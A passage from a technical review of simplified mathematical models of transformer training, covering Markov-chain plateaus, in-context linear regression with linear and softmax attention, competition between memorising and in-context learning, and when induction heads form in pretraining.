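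*Attention with Markov* proves the corresponding results for the full one-layer network. On alternating chains, the unigram solution is a local minimum with weight tying and a saddle without it. In the experiments, networks without weight tying always reached the bigram solution, while networks with it often got stuck. Removing weight tying is therefore a simpler remedy than choosing special starting weights, and it doesn't require knowing whether the chain alternates.

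Adding layers also helped. Makkuva and colleagues found that, with weight tying and the same alternating chain, transformers with two or more layers stalled at the unigram loss and then dropped to the bigram loss. They had no theory for this, and the two-number model doesn't explain it. If the weights in all layers are small, the direct path from input to output still favours the current state, so the embedding should shrink as it does with one layer, where the two-number model predicts permanent failure.

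A finite training run can't always distinguish these two cases. In the same paper, Makkuva and colleagues tried chains in which the next state depends on the one before the current state. Networks of every depth they tested ended at the unigram solution unless the researchers limited how far back attention could reach. A limit of about 50 positions was enough for one layer, but deeper networks needed a tighter one. In *Transformers on Markov data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) later found that transformers of fixed depth learn such higher-order chains if trained long enough, and noted that this contradicts earlier findings. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been long plateaus. That is less likely for the one-layer network on the alternating chain, given the proof of a local minimum.

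### Later work on deeper networks

Work from 2025 supports the view that simpler solutions slow deeper networks down, but on a different task, in which each sequence has its own chain. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) argues that solutions using too few of the preceding states are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer learns an induction head for such chains. However, the analysis relies on simplifications that the paper compares to a good choice of initial weights, so it doesn't show what happens from a bad one.

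The scale of the initial weights also matters in larger networks. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) made 156 variants of trained language models by replacing the weights inside them with random ones, at scales from 0.005 to 1. The scale determined whether the internal vectors collapsed towards one another or turned into noise. Eight trained models lay between these extremes. But the random networks weren't trained, so the experiment can't show which would have learned successfully.

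There appears to be no published test of the starting regions on a network with more than one layer. Makkuva and colleagues list deeper architectures as an open problem. Such a test would have to vary the initial embedding and MLP strengths separately and count how many runs reach each solution. The runs would also have to be long enough to distinguish a lasting failure from a slow escape.

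## Exact reductions for in-context linear regression

Attention contributes nothing to the prediction in the two-number model of Makkuva and colleagues, but for in-context linear regression a single attention layer computes the whole prediction. Theorists can still solve that layer's training almost exactly if they leave out the softmax.

Each prompt contains $N$ input-output pairs that follow the same hidden rule, and then a query input without its output. With one-dimensional inputs, a prompt might contain 2 → 6, −1 → −3 and then 4, and the answer is 12. In general, each input $x_n$ is a vector with $D$ entries, its output is $y_n = w^\top x_n$, and the network has to predict $w^\top x_q$ for the query $x_q$. Every prompt has a new random $w$ with mean zero, so memorising any one rule is useless.

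Linear attention uses the raw scores, divided by $N$, in place of the softmax shares. An example can therefore receive a negative weight, and the weights need not add up to one. With one value weight $v$ that scales the retrieved outputs, a head predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{v}{N}\sum_n y_n\,(W_K x_n)^\top(W_Q x_q) = v\,\beta^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n$$

The head extracts only the vector $\beta$ from the examples. Despite the name, training is nonlinear because the prediction contains a product of three trainable factors.

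### One equation per direction

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and vary independently along $D$ directions, with variance $\lambda_d$ along direction $d$. This variance is the strength of the direction, and theorists often call the direction a mode. In the simplest solvable version, $v$ stays at 1, and the key and query matrices start diagonal in these directions, with entries $k_d$ and $q_d$. The mean squared error is then

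$$\mathcal L = \sum_d \lambda_d\left(1 - 2\lambda_d k_d q_d + c_d\lambda_d^2k_d^2q_d^2\right), \qquad c_d = 1 + \frac1N\left(1 + \frac{\sum_j\lambda_j}{\lambda_d}\right)$$

No term mixes the weights of two directions, so each direction trains independently. The matrices also stay diagonal, by the same sign-flip argument as for the induction head. But swapping two coordinates now changes the data distribution if their strengths differ, so each direction needs its own number.

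Let $k_d$ and $q_d$ start equal, and write $s = c_d\lambda_dk_dq_d$ for the fraction of the final solution that the head has learned in direction $d$. Gradient flow on half the loss gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2\lambda_d^2\,s(1-s), \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2\lambda_d^2}\ln\left(\frac1{s_0}-1\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting value and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which $s$ reaches one half. The solution is an S-shaped curve. The strength enters squared because it limits the signal twice, once through the query, which varies little along a weak direction, and once through $\beta$, whose component along that direction is also small.

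Halving the strength therefore makes learning about four times slower. With long prompts and $k_d = q_d = 0.01$ at the start, the transition comes at about 32 units of time for a strength of 0.4, 135 for 0.2 and 576 for 0.1. Each halving multiplies the time by a factor closer to 4.3 than to 4 because a weaker direction also has a smaller $s_0$, which increases the logarithm.

The total loss falls in visible steps when the strengths are far enough apart. A direction needs about $2.2/\lambda_d^2$ units to go from 10% to 90% of its final value. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.2 give two separate drops, but 0.4 and 0.35 give overlapping transitions.

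### One drop or many

In the calculation above, the value weight was fixed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, let it learn too, and compared heads that merge the key and query matrices with heads that keep them separate. (This is a different group from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who trained a transformer to imitate a simple target function.)

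In a merged head, one matrix $U$ replaces $W_K^\top W_Q$. If $U$ is diagonal with entries $u_d$, and $s_d = c_d\lambda_dvu_d$ is again the learned fraction, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du_d}{dt} = \lambda_d^2\,v\,(1-s_d), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \sum_d\lambda_d^2\,u_d\,(1-s_d)$$

The same $v$ appears in the equation for every direction. Once it has grown, all the $u_d$ receive a gradient at once, whatever their own size. Weak directions still take longer, but they approach their targets gradually and have no plateau of their own. The only places where training can stop are zero and the final solution, so the loss has one plateau and one drop. For small starting weights of size $w_0$, the plateau lasts about

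$$\frac{\ln(1/w_0)}{\sqrt{\sum_d\lambda_d^4}}$$

Zhang and colleagues derive a closed-form expression for the whole training curve when all strengths are 1. With $D = 4$, each tenfold reduction of the starting weights delays the drop by 1.15 units.

Real transformers have separate matrices, and each head's keys and queries have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. In the extreme case, a head's key and query each consist of a single vector, so the head can handle only one direction. It then has three factors to learn, $v$, $k$ and $q$. Simulations and some further analysis led Zhang and colleagues to assume that the three grow to equal size along the same direction while the other heads barely change. One number per head then remains:

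$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda_d^2v^2 - c_d\lambda_d^3v^5$$

Starting from a small $v_0$, the head takes about $1/(\lambda_d^2v_0)$ units of time to grow. As before, halving the strength $\lambda_d$ makes this four times longer, but there is no longer a logarithmic factor. The starting scale matters much more than before, since reducing $v_0$ tenfold makes the growth time ten times longer.

Training proceeds as follows:

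1. The strongest direction gives the largest gradient, so one head aligns its key and query with it and grows.
2. When that head has fitted the direction, the error along it is nearly gone, and so is the gradient it gave to the other heads.
3. The strongest remaining direction now dominates. A second head has to grow from its small starting value, which produces another plateau.

This repeats until all $D$ directions are in use. Training could stall at $2^D$ solutions, one for each subset of directions, but a run from small weights visits only $D+1$ of them. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives the same order from a different theory, in which each inactive head turns towards the strongest direction that no active head has captured.

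The heights of the plateaus can be calculated from the data alone, because each learned direction lowers the loss by $\lambda_d/c_d$. Zhang and colleagues simulated four heads with prompts of 31 examples and directions of strength 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives loss levels of 1.00, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and six runs from different random initial weights matched these well. The one-number equation also closely matched the growth of each head's value weight.

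On an intermediate plateau, the network performs principal component regression, fitting the rule using only the directions in which the inputs vary most. Merged and separate heads end at the same solution, which approximates least squares. Exact least squares would recover $w$ perfectly from 31 noise-free examples in four dimensions, but the network is left with a loss of 0.14 because it corrects for the average variation of all training inputs rather than the variation in the current prompt.

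### When merging matters

The number of directions each head can represent determines how many plateaus are visible. Zhang and colleagues varied this number for eight-dimensional inputs. Heads with one direction each gave eight plateaus. Heads with two directions gave clear plateaus only after 0, 2, 4 and 6 learned directions, and heads with four directions only after 0 and 4. Once a head has learned its first direction, its value weight is already large, so it learns its other directions faster. A head with separate matrices that covers all the directions should therefore behave much like a merged one. The long series of plateaus comes from combining separate matrices with a limit on how many directions each head can represent.

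Larger initial weights shortened every plateau, and at the largest scale the loss of both kinds of network fell smoothly from the start. Zhang and colleagues note that initial weights in practice often lie between the very small and very large extremes.

This may be why published results differ on how much difference merging makes. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) reports similar training dynamics for merged and separate weights in a similar linear model, and uses this to justify merging. But the separate weights eventually generalised better when training data was scarce.

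On this task, merging the key and query matrices does not affect the final solution but can change the length and number of plateaus. The quadratic law for the induction head and the 19-dimensional proof both come from networks with merged matrices, so the exponent in the law might change if the keys and queries had to grow separately. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that the choice can produce very different trajectories but uses the merged form. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also merges the matrices, and it replaces the value matrix with the identity.

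### Two numbers for each softmax head

Softmax makes the equations much harder, but trained softmax heads have a simple form on this task. He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) trained one attention layer with separate query, key, value and output matrices on prompts of 40 examples. The inputs had five equally strong dimensions, and the outputs contained noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. They used Adam for 500,000 steps, starting from ordinary random weights.

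In every head, the product of the key and query matrices became a multiple of the identity, $\omega I$, in the block that compares inputs. The product of the output and value matrices kept a single relevant entry, $\mu$, which scales the retrieved outputs. Two numbers per head therefore describe the prediction:

$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h\,\frac{\sum_n y_n\,e^{\omega_h x_n^\top x_q}}{\sum_n e^{\omega_h x_n^\top x_q}}$$

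A positive $\omega$ gives more weight to examples that resemble the query, and a negative $\omega$ to those that point in the opposite direction. The form appeared early in training and persisted while $\omega$ and $\mu$ continued to change.

With Gaussian inputs and a very long prompt, each softmax average equals $\omega_h\,w^\top x_q$, so softmax and linear attention make the same prediction. A short prompt adds noise, because the exponentials concentrate attention on a few examples. He and colleagues derived an approximate loss that contains both effects:

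$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = \sigma^2 + \Big(1-\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{g,h}\mu_g\mu_h\,e^{D\omega_g\omega_h}$$

The squared term measures how far the average prediction is from the correct one, and the last term measures the noise from having only $N$ examples.

A single head with a small $\omega$ attends almost evenly and needs a large $\mu$, which also magnifies the random average of the 40 outputs, while one with a large $\omega$ relies on few examples. Two heads with opposite signs avoid both problems. They retrieve the same random average, so subtracting one from the other removes it, and the pair can attend almost evenly and use all the examples. The difference of their exponentials is nearly proportional to the score $x_n^\top x_q$, so the pair approximates linear attention, apart from a correction for the mean of the inputs.

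Gradient descent reaches this arrangement from small weights in two stages. At first, $\mu_h$ and $\omega_h$ drive each other's growth, as $a$ and $b$ do in the two-parameter example, so the two take the same sign in each head. The noise term also pushes the sum of all the $\mu_h$ towards zero, which requires both positive and negative heads. Later, the exponentials push the $\omega_h$ towards the same absolute size. In the fully trained networks, $\omega$ first rose and then fell, while the total $\mu$ of the positive heads rose throughout.

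Minimising the approximate loss for $D = 5$ and $N = 40$ makes a numerical comparison with the trained networks possible.

| Quantity | Trained with Adam | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| One head, $\omega$ | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| One head, $\mu$ | 1.42 | 1.63 |
| Two heads, $\omega$ | About ±0.13 | Tends to zero |
| Two heads, $\mu$ when $\omega = \pm0.13$ | About ±3.50 | ±3.38 |

The formula is about 15% off for one head and 4% off for the two-head value of $\mu$. It also gives losses of 0.37 for one head and 0.22 for two, consistent with the advantage of multiple heads in the experiments. It can't predict exactly where $\omega$ stops with two heads, because the loss barely changes with $\omega$ as long as $\mu$ adjusts to match. Changing $\omega$ from 0.3 to 0.13 lowers the loss by less than 0.004. He et al. attribute the final value of $\omega$ to the learning rate, the batch size and the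 length of training.

With four heads, the network learned nearly the same predictor. One head was positive, two were negative and shared the opposite function, and the fourth had weights near zero and contributed nothing. Such dummy heads do not always appear. The reduced model describes the set of possible arrangements, but chance in training determines which one a run reaches.

### The conditions on the approximate loss

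The theorem behind the formula requires that $D$ exceed $\log N$ and, up to constant factors, that $\omega$ stay below $\sqrt{\log N/D}$ and $\mu$ below $N^{1/5}$. Its error is of order $DH^2N^{-1/5}$, where $H$ is the number of heads. With two heads and the experimental values of $D$ and $N$, this expression is about 9.6, far larger than the loss. If the hidden constant were one, reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 300 billion examples per prompt. A more general version of the theorem allows other trade-offs between these limits, but at 40 examples a direct comparison is better evidence. He and colleagues plotted the exact and approximate losses for two opposite heads and found close agreement, especially for small $\omega$ or $\mu$.

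The agreement in the table concerns the solution, and the formula is less suitable for predicting how long training takes. The experiments trained four matrices per head, but the equations treat $\omega$ and $\mu$ as directly adjustable, which merges key with query and output with value. The equations also assume plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and they describe training only after the weights have taken the two-number form.

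### Evidence from nonlinear transformers

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments on the same data with softmax attention. Merged heads again produced one abrupt drop in the loss, and separate one-direction heads produced several drops with slow phases in between. This is stronger evidence than a matching loss curve alone, because the same change to the architecture had the same effect with and without softmax. But it supports only the prediction of how many drops occur. They derived no equation for the growth of a softmax head, so the timing of the drops remains unexplained.

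*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) also proves that, if prompts are long enough, gradient flow on a softmax layer comes as close as desired to the best possible loss on this task. The theorem guarantees that such a length exists, but it doesn't establish whether 31 or 40 examples are enough. At any length, softmax still differs from linear attention in that it rescales automatically when a prompt gets longer, whereas linear attention has to divide by the new length. In the experiments of He and colleagues, softmax networks trained on 40-example prompts improved when given more examples.

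A broader argument for the linear model is that it shares several optimisation features with full transformers. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists three: Adam outperforms stochastic gradient descent, gradient noise often takes extreme values, and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. These similarities make linear attention a reasonable model for studying optimisers, but many other models share them, and they don't test the equation for a single direction.

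*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a GPT-2 model, a full transformer with softmax and MLPs, trained on in-context regression with ten-dimensional inputs. The loss dropped sooner when training mixed linear, sparse and nonlinear rules than when it used any one type alone. The equations above can't predict this earlier drop because they describe only one type of rule.

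A similar-looking curve on an unrelated task is much weaker evidence. Transformers that learn modular arithmetic often have a plateau and a sudden drop too, as Gopalani and Hu's network did with sums modulo 17. However, if all numbers are equally frequent, the inputs have no strong and weak directions, and the equation for one direction would give them all the same transition time. Networks trained on modular arithmetic can also show grokking, where they fit their training examples long before they solve new ones. A model that trains on the population loss can't reproduce that delay, because it doesn't distinguish training examples from new ones. A quantitative test would require calculating the strengths from the arithmetic data, predicting the transition times before training, and comparing them with the run.

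## Models of competition between memorising and generalising

In the regression tasks of Zhang and colleagues and of He and colleagues, every prompt has a new rule, so the network has nothing to memorise. Most training data is limited, so a network can either memorise the answers or learn to use the context, as it can in Reddy's task. Small transformers often memorise when their data contains few distinct tasks and switch abruptly to in-context learning when it contains many.

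Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that networks trained on more tasks switch from memorising to generalising because memorising more tasks takes longer. Above a certain number of tasks, the in-context solution forms first. The more obvious explanation is that the network lacks the capacity to memorise all the tasks.

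### One circuit that memorises and one that copies

Nguyen and Reddy's task uses a fixed collection of $K$ items, each a random vector with 63 entries and a label of +1 or −1. A sequence lists $N = 100$ labelled items from the collection and then repeats one of them without its label, which the network must predict. Each item in the list shares a token with its label, so copying requires no previous-token head and one attention layer is enough. The network had one attention head followed by a three-layer MLP and was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. They tested copying on new items, and memory on sequences that left the queried item out of the context. The network memorised when $K$ was below about 10,000 and copied when $K$ was larger.

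To reduce this network, Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two circuits are independent. The MLP sees only the queried item and can only memorise, the attention head can only copy, and the network adds their outputs. They also assume that two numbers describe the head, the matching strength $m$ and the readout strength $r$. The logit for the label +1 is then

$$z = \varphi(x_q) + r\,\frac{\sum_j e^{m\,x_j\cdot x_q}\,\ell_j}{\sum_k e^{m\,x_k\cdot x_q}}$$

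where $x_q$ is the queried item, $\varphi$ is the MLP's output and $\ell_j$ is the label of item $j$. As in Reddy's earlier model, only the attention part is small. The MLP keeps its hundreds of thousands of weights. Nguyen and Reddy stress that they chose this form because it describes the behaviour well and did not derive it from the transformer.

Before copying emerges, gradient flow on the loss gives

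$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^m - c_2 r\right), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,r\,e^m$$

The coefficient $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. It starts at ½ and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises, while $c_2$ rises from ½ towards 1. Without the term $c_2r$, these are the equations that the model of Zucchet and colleagues follows on its plateau. If the MLP can't memorise anything, $c_1$ stays at ½, and copying emerges after about

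$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-m_0} \approx 2.5\,N e^{-m_0}$$

where $m_0$ is the starting value of $m$ and $r$ starts at zero. For $m_0 = 0$, solving the equations numerically with the omitted term gives about $2.7N$.

At first the head spreads its attention over 100 items and barely affects the loss, so the MLP learns as if the head were absent. The MLP does affect the head, which learns more slowly as the MLP improves because both of the head's equations contain $c_1$. If $c_1$ falls to zero soon enough, the network never learns to copy. Once copying has emerged, it slows the MLP's learning, because the MLP's gradient is multiplied by about $e^{-r}$, or 0.007 for $r = 5$.

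### Where the threshold comes from

Copying emerges if the MLP makes enough errors over the whole of its training:

$$2\int_0^\infty c_1\,dt > \sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-m_0}$$

Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP by itself on collections of 500 to 50,000 items and found that the left side grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The threshold for $K$ is therefore proportional to $(N e^{-m_0})^{1/0.7}$. Doubling the context length should raise the threshold by a factor of 2.7, and lowering the starting value $m_0$ by 0.2 raises it by a third, so near the threshold, random differences in the initial weights determine which solution a network reaches.

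The same inequality applies when the MLP lacks the capacity to memorise the whole collection. Its errors would then add up without limit, and copying would always emerge eventually. Very skewed data can have the same effect, because the rarest items remain unlearned. But the MLP's total error was finite for collections well above the threshold of 10,000 items, so this network still had the capacity to memorise when it switched to copying.

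Nguyen and Reddy tested six predictions on the original one-layer transformer, with all its weights free to change.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until copying emerges is proportional to $N$ | About 100 seeds per context length, new items at every step | Median time grew linearly |
| A few runs take much longer than the rest | At least 130 seeds per context length | Long-tailed distributions |
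| Threshold grows as $N^{1.43}$ | Threshold measured at several context lengths | $N^{1.41}$ |
| Near the threshold, runs learn to copy early or never | About 250 seeds with 9,666 items | Two groups, few runs in between |
| Copying can fail if both labels are equally common in every context | About 20 seeds for each $K$ | Many failures, much higher threshold |
| Once copying has emerged, memory loss is about $-\tfrac12\log$ of copying loss | Runs that later lost the ability to copy | Close match |

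The most convincing result is the agreement between 1.43, which comes from an MLP without attention, and 1.41, which comes from a complete network with a varying context length. A wrong model is unlikely to produce this match by accident, although the theory takes the exponent 0.7 from measurement and doesn't explain it.

The test with equally common labels resembles Reddy's earlier case with as many labels as context pairs. Normally one label is slightly more common in the context, and the queried item is slightly more likely to have that label, which pushes $r$ in the right direction. With exactly 50 items of each label, this push disappears, leaving the same kind of saddle.

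### Why in-context learning can fade

Some networks learn to use the context and then lose the ability if training continues. Copying already gives the right answer in Nguyen and Reddy's task, so memorising has little left to improve. They attribute the loss of copying to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training. With a penalty of $\lambda r^2/2$ on the readout strength, the loss after copying has emerged is approximately

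$$\mathcal L \approx c_3 e^{-r} + \frac{\lambda r^2}{2}$$

where $c_3$ falls from about 1 towards zero as the MLP memorises. The best value of $r$ satisfies $re^r = c_3/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.001$, it is 5.2 when $c_3 = 1$, about 1 when $c_3 = 0.003$ and only 0.09 when $c_3 = 0.0001$. As the MLP slowly memorises the items, the network depends less on copying, and the penalty shrinks the weights that copying needs.

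Without the penalty, $r$ keeps growing and copying never fades. In the full network, copying faded when Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention weights more than the MLP. A larger penalty on attention made copying fade sooner, and a very large one prevented it from emerging. These results support the mechanism, but most training applies the same penalty to the whole network, and its effects on the two circuits are then hard to separate.

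Memorising has a more direct advantage on the Markov chains used by Gibson and colleagues. Recognising one of a few hundred known chains takes less evidence than estimating all 90 free probabilities of an unknown one. A network that has memorised the chains can therefore reach a lower training loss than one that relies on an induction head, so weight decay is not needed to explain why memorising eventually replaces the induction head.

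### Two thresholds for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues trained their two-layer transformer on a fixed set of $K$ chains and found that it formed an induction head only when $K$ was above about 94. They located this threshold by searching for the smallest $K$ at which a measure of matching attention passed 0.45 within 10,000 steps. With fewer chains, the network first predicted from state frequencies, then used those frequencies to recognise the chain, and gradually learned to recognise it from pairs of neighbouring states.

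The idea of a race fits the two outcomes across 64 seeds at $K = 94$, the two groups in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment, and the two interventions that raised the threshold. Gibson and colleagues doubled the threshold by reducing the gradient on previous-token attention to a tenth and allowing ten times as many training steps. This left the architecture and data unchanged, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the rise.

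For the tenfold rise, they gave the last MLP a learned vector that identified the chain. This result is harder to interpret because the network no longer has to recognise the chain, which makes memorising easier as well as faster. In control runs, each change altered the speed of the intended circuit and had little effect on the other. Gibson and colleagues' mixture equation has no counterpart to the $K^{0.7}$ law, so it does not predict the factors of two and ten.

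Above 94 chains, the induction head forms first but may not last. Gibson and colleagues measured how long it took until the training loss fell below that of the best predictor that knows nothing about the particular chains, which requires memorising. This delay grew with the number of chains approximately as

$$(K_2 - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2 \approx 7{,}000$$

apart from an offset in the fit. According to this term, the delay is four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and 36 times as long for 6,000. Above $K_2$, the network should keep its induction head however long it trains.

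Timing alone does not predict such a limit. If memorising only became slower as chains were added, the delay would grow but remain finite, and memorising would always win in the end. Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to the way the network stores chains. Its memorising circuit works as follows:

1. The first attention layer and the first MLP encode each pair of neighbouring states.
2. The second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence. The result, called a task vector, identifies the chain.
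3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and produces the stored probabilities for the next state.

When they inserted the task vector from one sequence into the processing of another, the network predicted according to the first sequence's chain.

They then trained a smaller model of this circuit alone, which could not form an induction head. Even without this competition, it failed to memorise above a certain number of chains. The limit rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to about 100 entries, and fell tenfold when they removed a hidden layer from the second MLP. Adding a layer to the first MLP made almost no difference. The limit therefore seems to come more from turning a task vector into the right probabilities than from recognising the chain. A limit in the thousands is also plausible because 7,000 chains contain 630,000 free probabilities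 and the full network has about 91,000 weights.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 94, because no finite run can show that a network would never memorise. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from four seeds. A second extrapolation, from the shrinking share of chains that the network memorised, gave about 5,000.

The smaller model also shows that a circuit's role can change between memorising and generalising. With enough different chains and a task vector of at least about 100 entries, the model learned to predict new chains almost optimally without an induction head. A reduced model that assigns each circuit a fixed role can't represent this change.

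### Circuits that share parts

Independence is plausible in Nguyen and Reddy's network because the MLP can memorise without using attention. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a network without MLPs, in which both solutions have to use the same attention heads. The network and task (labelling an image from two labelled examples) were close to those in their clamping experiments, except that the 12,800 image classes now kept their labels throughout training. The network could therefore either copy the label from the example of the same class or remember it.

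An induction head emerged and later faded, giving way to a strategy that used both memory and context. The final network had memorised which label belonged to the image but produced it only if that label was in the context. When the correct label was in the context but attached to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other context label 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network chose it from all 12,800 labels only 0.08% of the time.

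Singh and colleagues found that this hybrid solution reuses the second layer of the induction head. When they inserted the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, behaviour hardly changed in any version from after the induction head had formed. The heads in the first layer, however, switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one when the network went from copying to relying on memory.

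This sharing helped the induction head form. When Singh and colleagues assigned new labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, training got stuck on a long plateau. Copying emerged quickly when they supplied the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary run. Those weights might have carried traces of an earlier induction head, so the researchers repeated the experiment with weights from a network that had never been able to copy. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

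Their reduced model has four vectors, with 220 numbers in total. With a single number in place of each vector and all target values set to 1, its loss becomes

$$\mathcal L = \left[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\right](1-dbc)^2 + \alpha a^2d^2$$

Here $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, and $a$ and $d$ for the first-layer attention needed by copying and by the hybrid solution, respectively. The gradients on $a$ and $d$ both contain the factor $bc$, so training the shared layer for one solution also helps the other. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which makes the two solutions compete.

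Singh and colleagues made $d$ slower to learn by giving it 160 entries and each of the other vectors 20. Copying therefore emerges first, with $a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$, but it leaves a loss of $\mu$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $-2\mu$ there, so $d$ starts to grow and eventually drives $a$ to zero. If $\mu = 0$, this derivative is zero and copying lasts.

To test this, Singh and colleagues looked for data on which copying would be as good as the hybrid solution. In the original data, the context showed a different image from the queried one, which makes matching harder. When they used the same image in both places, the induction head persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, but the comparison there is weaker because copying had not completely faded on the original data by the end of the run. The few-parameter model led them to this intervention,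 although it contains no images and they had to judge for themselves which change to the data would correspond to $\mu = 0$.

In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, copying emerges fastest when memorising is impossible, because $c_1$ then stays at its maximum. In the network of Singh and colleagues, however, removing the alternative to copying made copying emerge more slowly. Both results can be right because the architectures differ, but a model of two independent circuits would predict the wrong sign for this effect in Singh and colleagues' network.

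The Markov chain network lies between these cases. When an induction head competes with memorising based on state frequencies, the two have little in common, and slowing previous-token attention delays only the induction head. The later memorising circuit uses pairs of states and also needs previous-token attention, so it can build on what the induction head has learned. Treating the circuits as independent may therefore describe the threshold at 94 chains better than the slow loss of the induction head at larger $K$.

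### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of two ideal predictors, without modelling circuits or gradients. The memorising predictor assumes that every sequence comes from one of the $K$ training tasks, while the generalising predictor allows for any task from the wider distribution. Reddy is also an author of this paper.

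The weight on the memorising predictor after $t$ training steps is $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = \gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\left(B_M^{\,\beta} - B_G^{\,\beta}\right)$$

The quantity $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. $B_M$ and $B_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, measured by the compressed size of their code and data. $B_M$ grows with $K$ because the memorising predictor includes a list of all the tasks.

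Of the three fitted parameters, $\gamma$ scales the evidence from training, $\alpha$ makes each further step count for less, and $\beta$ controls how strongly complexity counts. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours generalising. The loss term grows with $t$ and eventually favours memorising, so the formula reproduces the late disappearance of in-context learning without weight decay.

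Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and a classification task modelled on Nguyen and Reddy's. For each setting, they fitted the three parameters to part of the data from 11 training runs and predicted the rest. Across 72 variations in MLP width, context length and task dimension, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the network's regression outputs. It agreed with 92% of the network's classifications, and its urn predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's.

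These figures are high for three parameters, but much of the fit comes from the two ideal predictors. The network behaves almost exactly like one of them over most of the tested range, so the formula mainly has to capture where the network switches between them and how gradually.

It also predicts when memorising overtakes generalising, by setting $\eta$ to zero:

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(B_M^{\,\beta} - B_G^{\,\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

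If $\alpha$ were ½, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time. In the urn task, the time did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two measured transitions came later than predicted. Under the formula, generalisation can last forever if $\Delta L$ shrinks to zero, which happens when there are so many training tasks that knowing the list no longer helps. Under Gibson and colleagues' storage limit, it can last forever without $\Delta L$ reaching zero.

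Many experiments fit both accounts. For instance, wider MLPs memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell as width increased, and they interpret this as a smaller penalty on complexity. A model based on learning speeds could explain the same result if wider MLPs memorise faster.

The accounts differ more clearly on the effect of random seeds. The formula gives every network with the same data and training time the same weighting of the two predictors, so at the boundary each network should average them equally. Nguyen and Reddy, and Gibson and colleagues, instead found two separate groups of runs near their thresholds. But Wurgaft and colleagues mostly studied the later change from generalising to memorising, which is gradual, and the formula may describe that stage better.

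Slowing a single circuit would be a sharper test. Reducing the gradient on previous-token attention leaves both ideal predictors, their losses and their compressed sizes unchanged. With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fitted to ordinary runs and then held fixed, the formula predicts that the boundary stays put, while a race between circuits predicts a shift towards more memorising. Gibson and colleagues' twofold shift favours the race, though nobody appears to have fitted the formula to their runs. The parameters have to stay fixed because Wurgaft and colleagues allow them to depend on how the network learns, so refitting them could explain at least part of the shift.

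## Tests against the training of language models

Most of the full networks described so far are small and learn artificial tasks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, breaks many of the assumptions behind the equations, because the text requires many kinds of prediction, each step uses a random batch, and the optimiser is usually a form of Adam. Researchers have still found simple formulas for two events in pretraining, the formation of induction heads and the appearance of attention sinks. Attention sinks are tokens that receive most of a head's attention although they carry little information. The first token of a text is usually a sink.

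### A formula for when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web text. Most had two layers, eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters, and the largest had 24 layers and 350 million parameters. For the smallest model, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens, changing one at a time.

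To detect an induction head, they gave each model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. They then fitted three straight segments to the best head's score over training and called the first bend the emergence point.

Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed an induction head. For the other 29 runs and six published Pythia models, the number of training steps until emergence was approximately

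$$U = e^{13.263}\,B^{-0.369}\,C^{-0.616}$$

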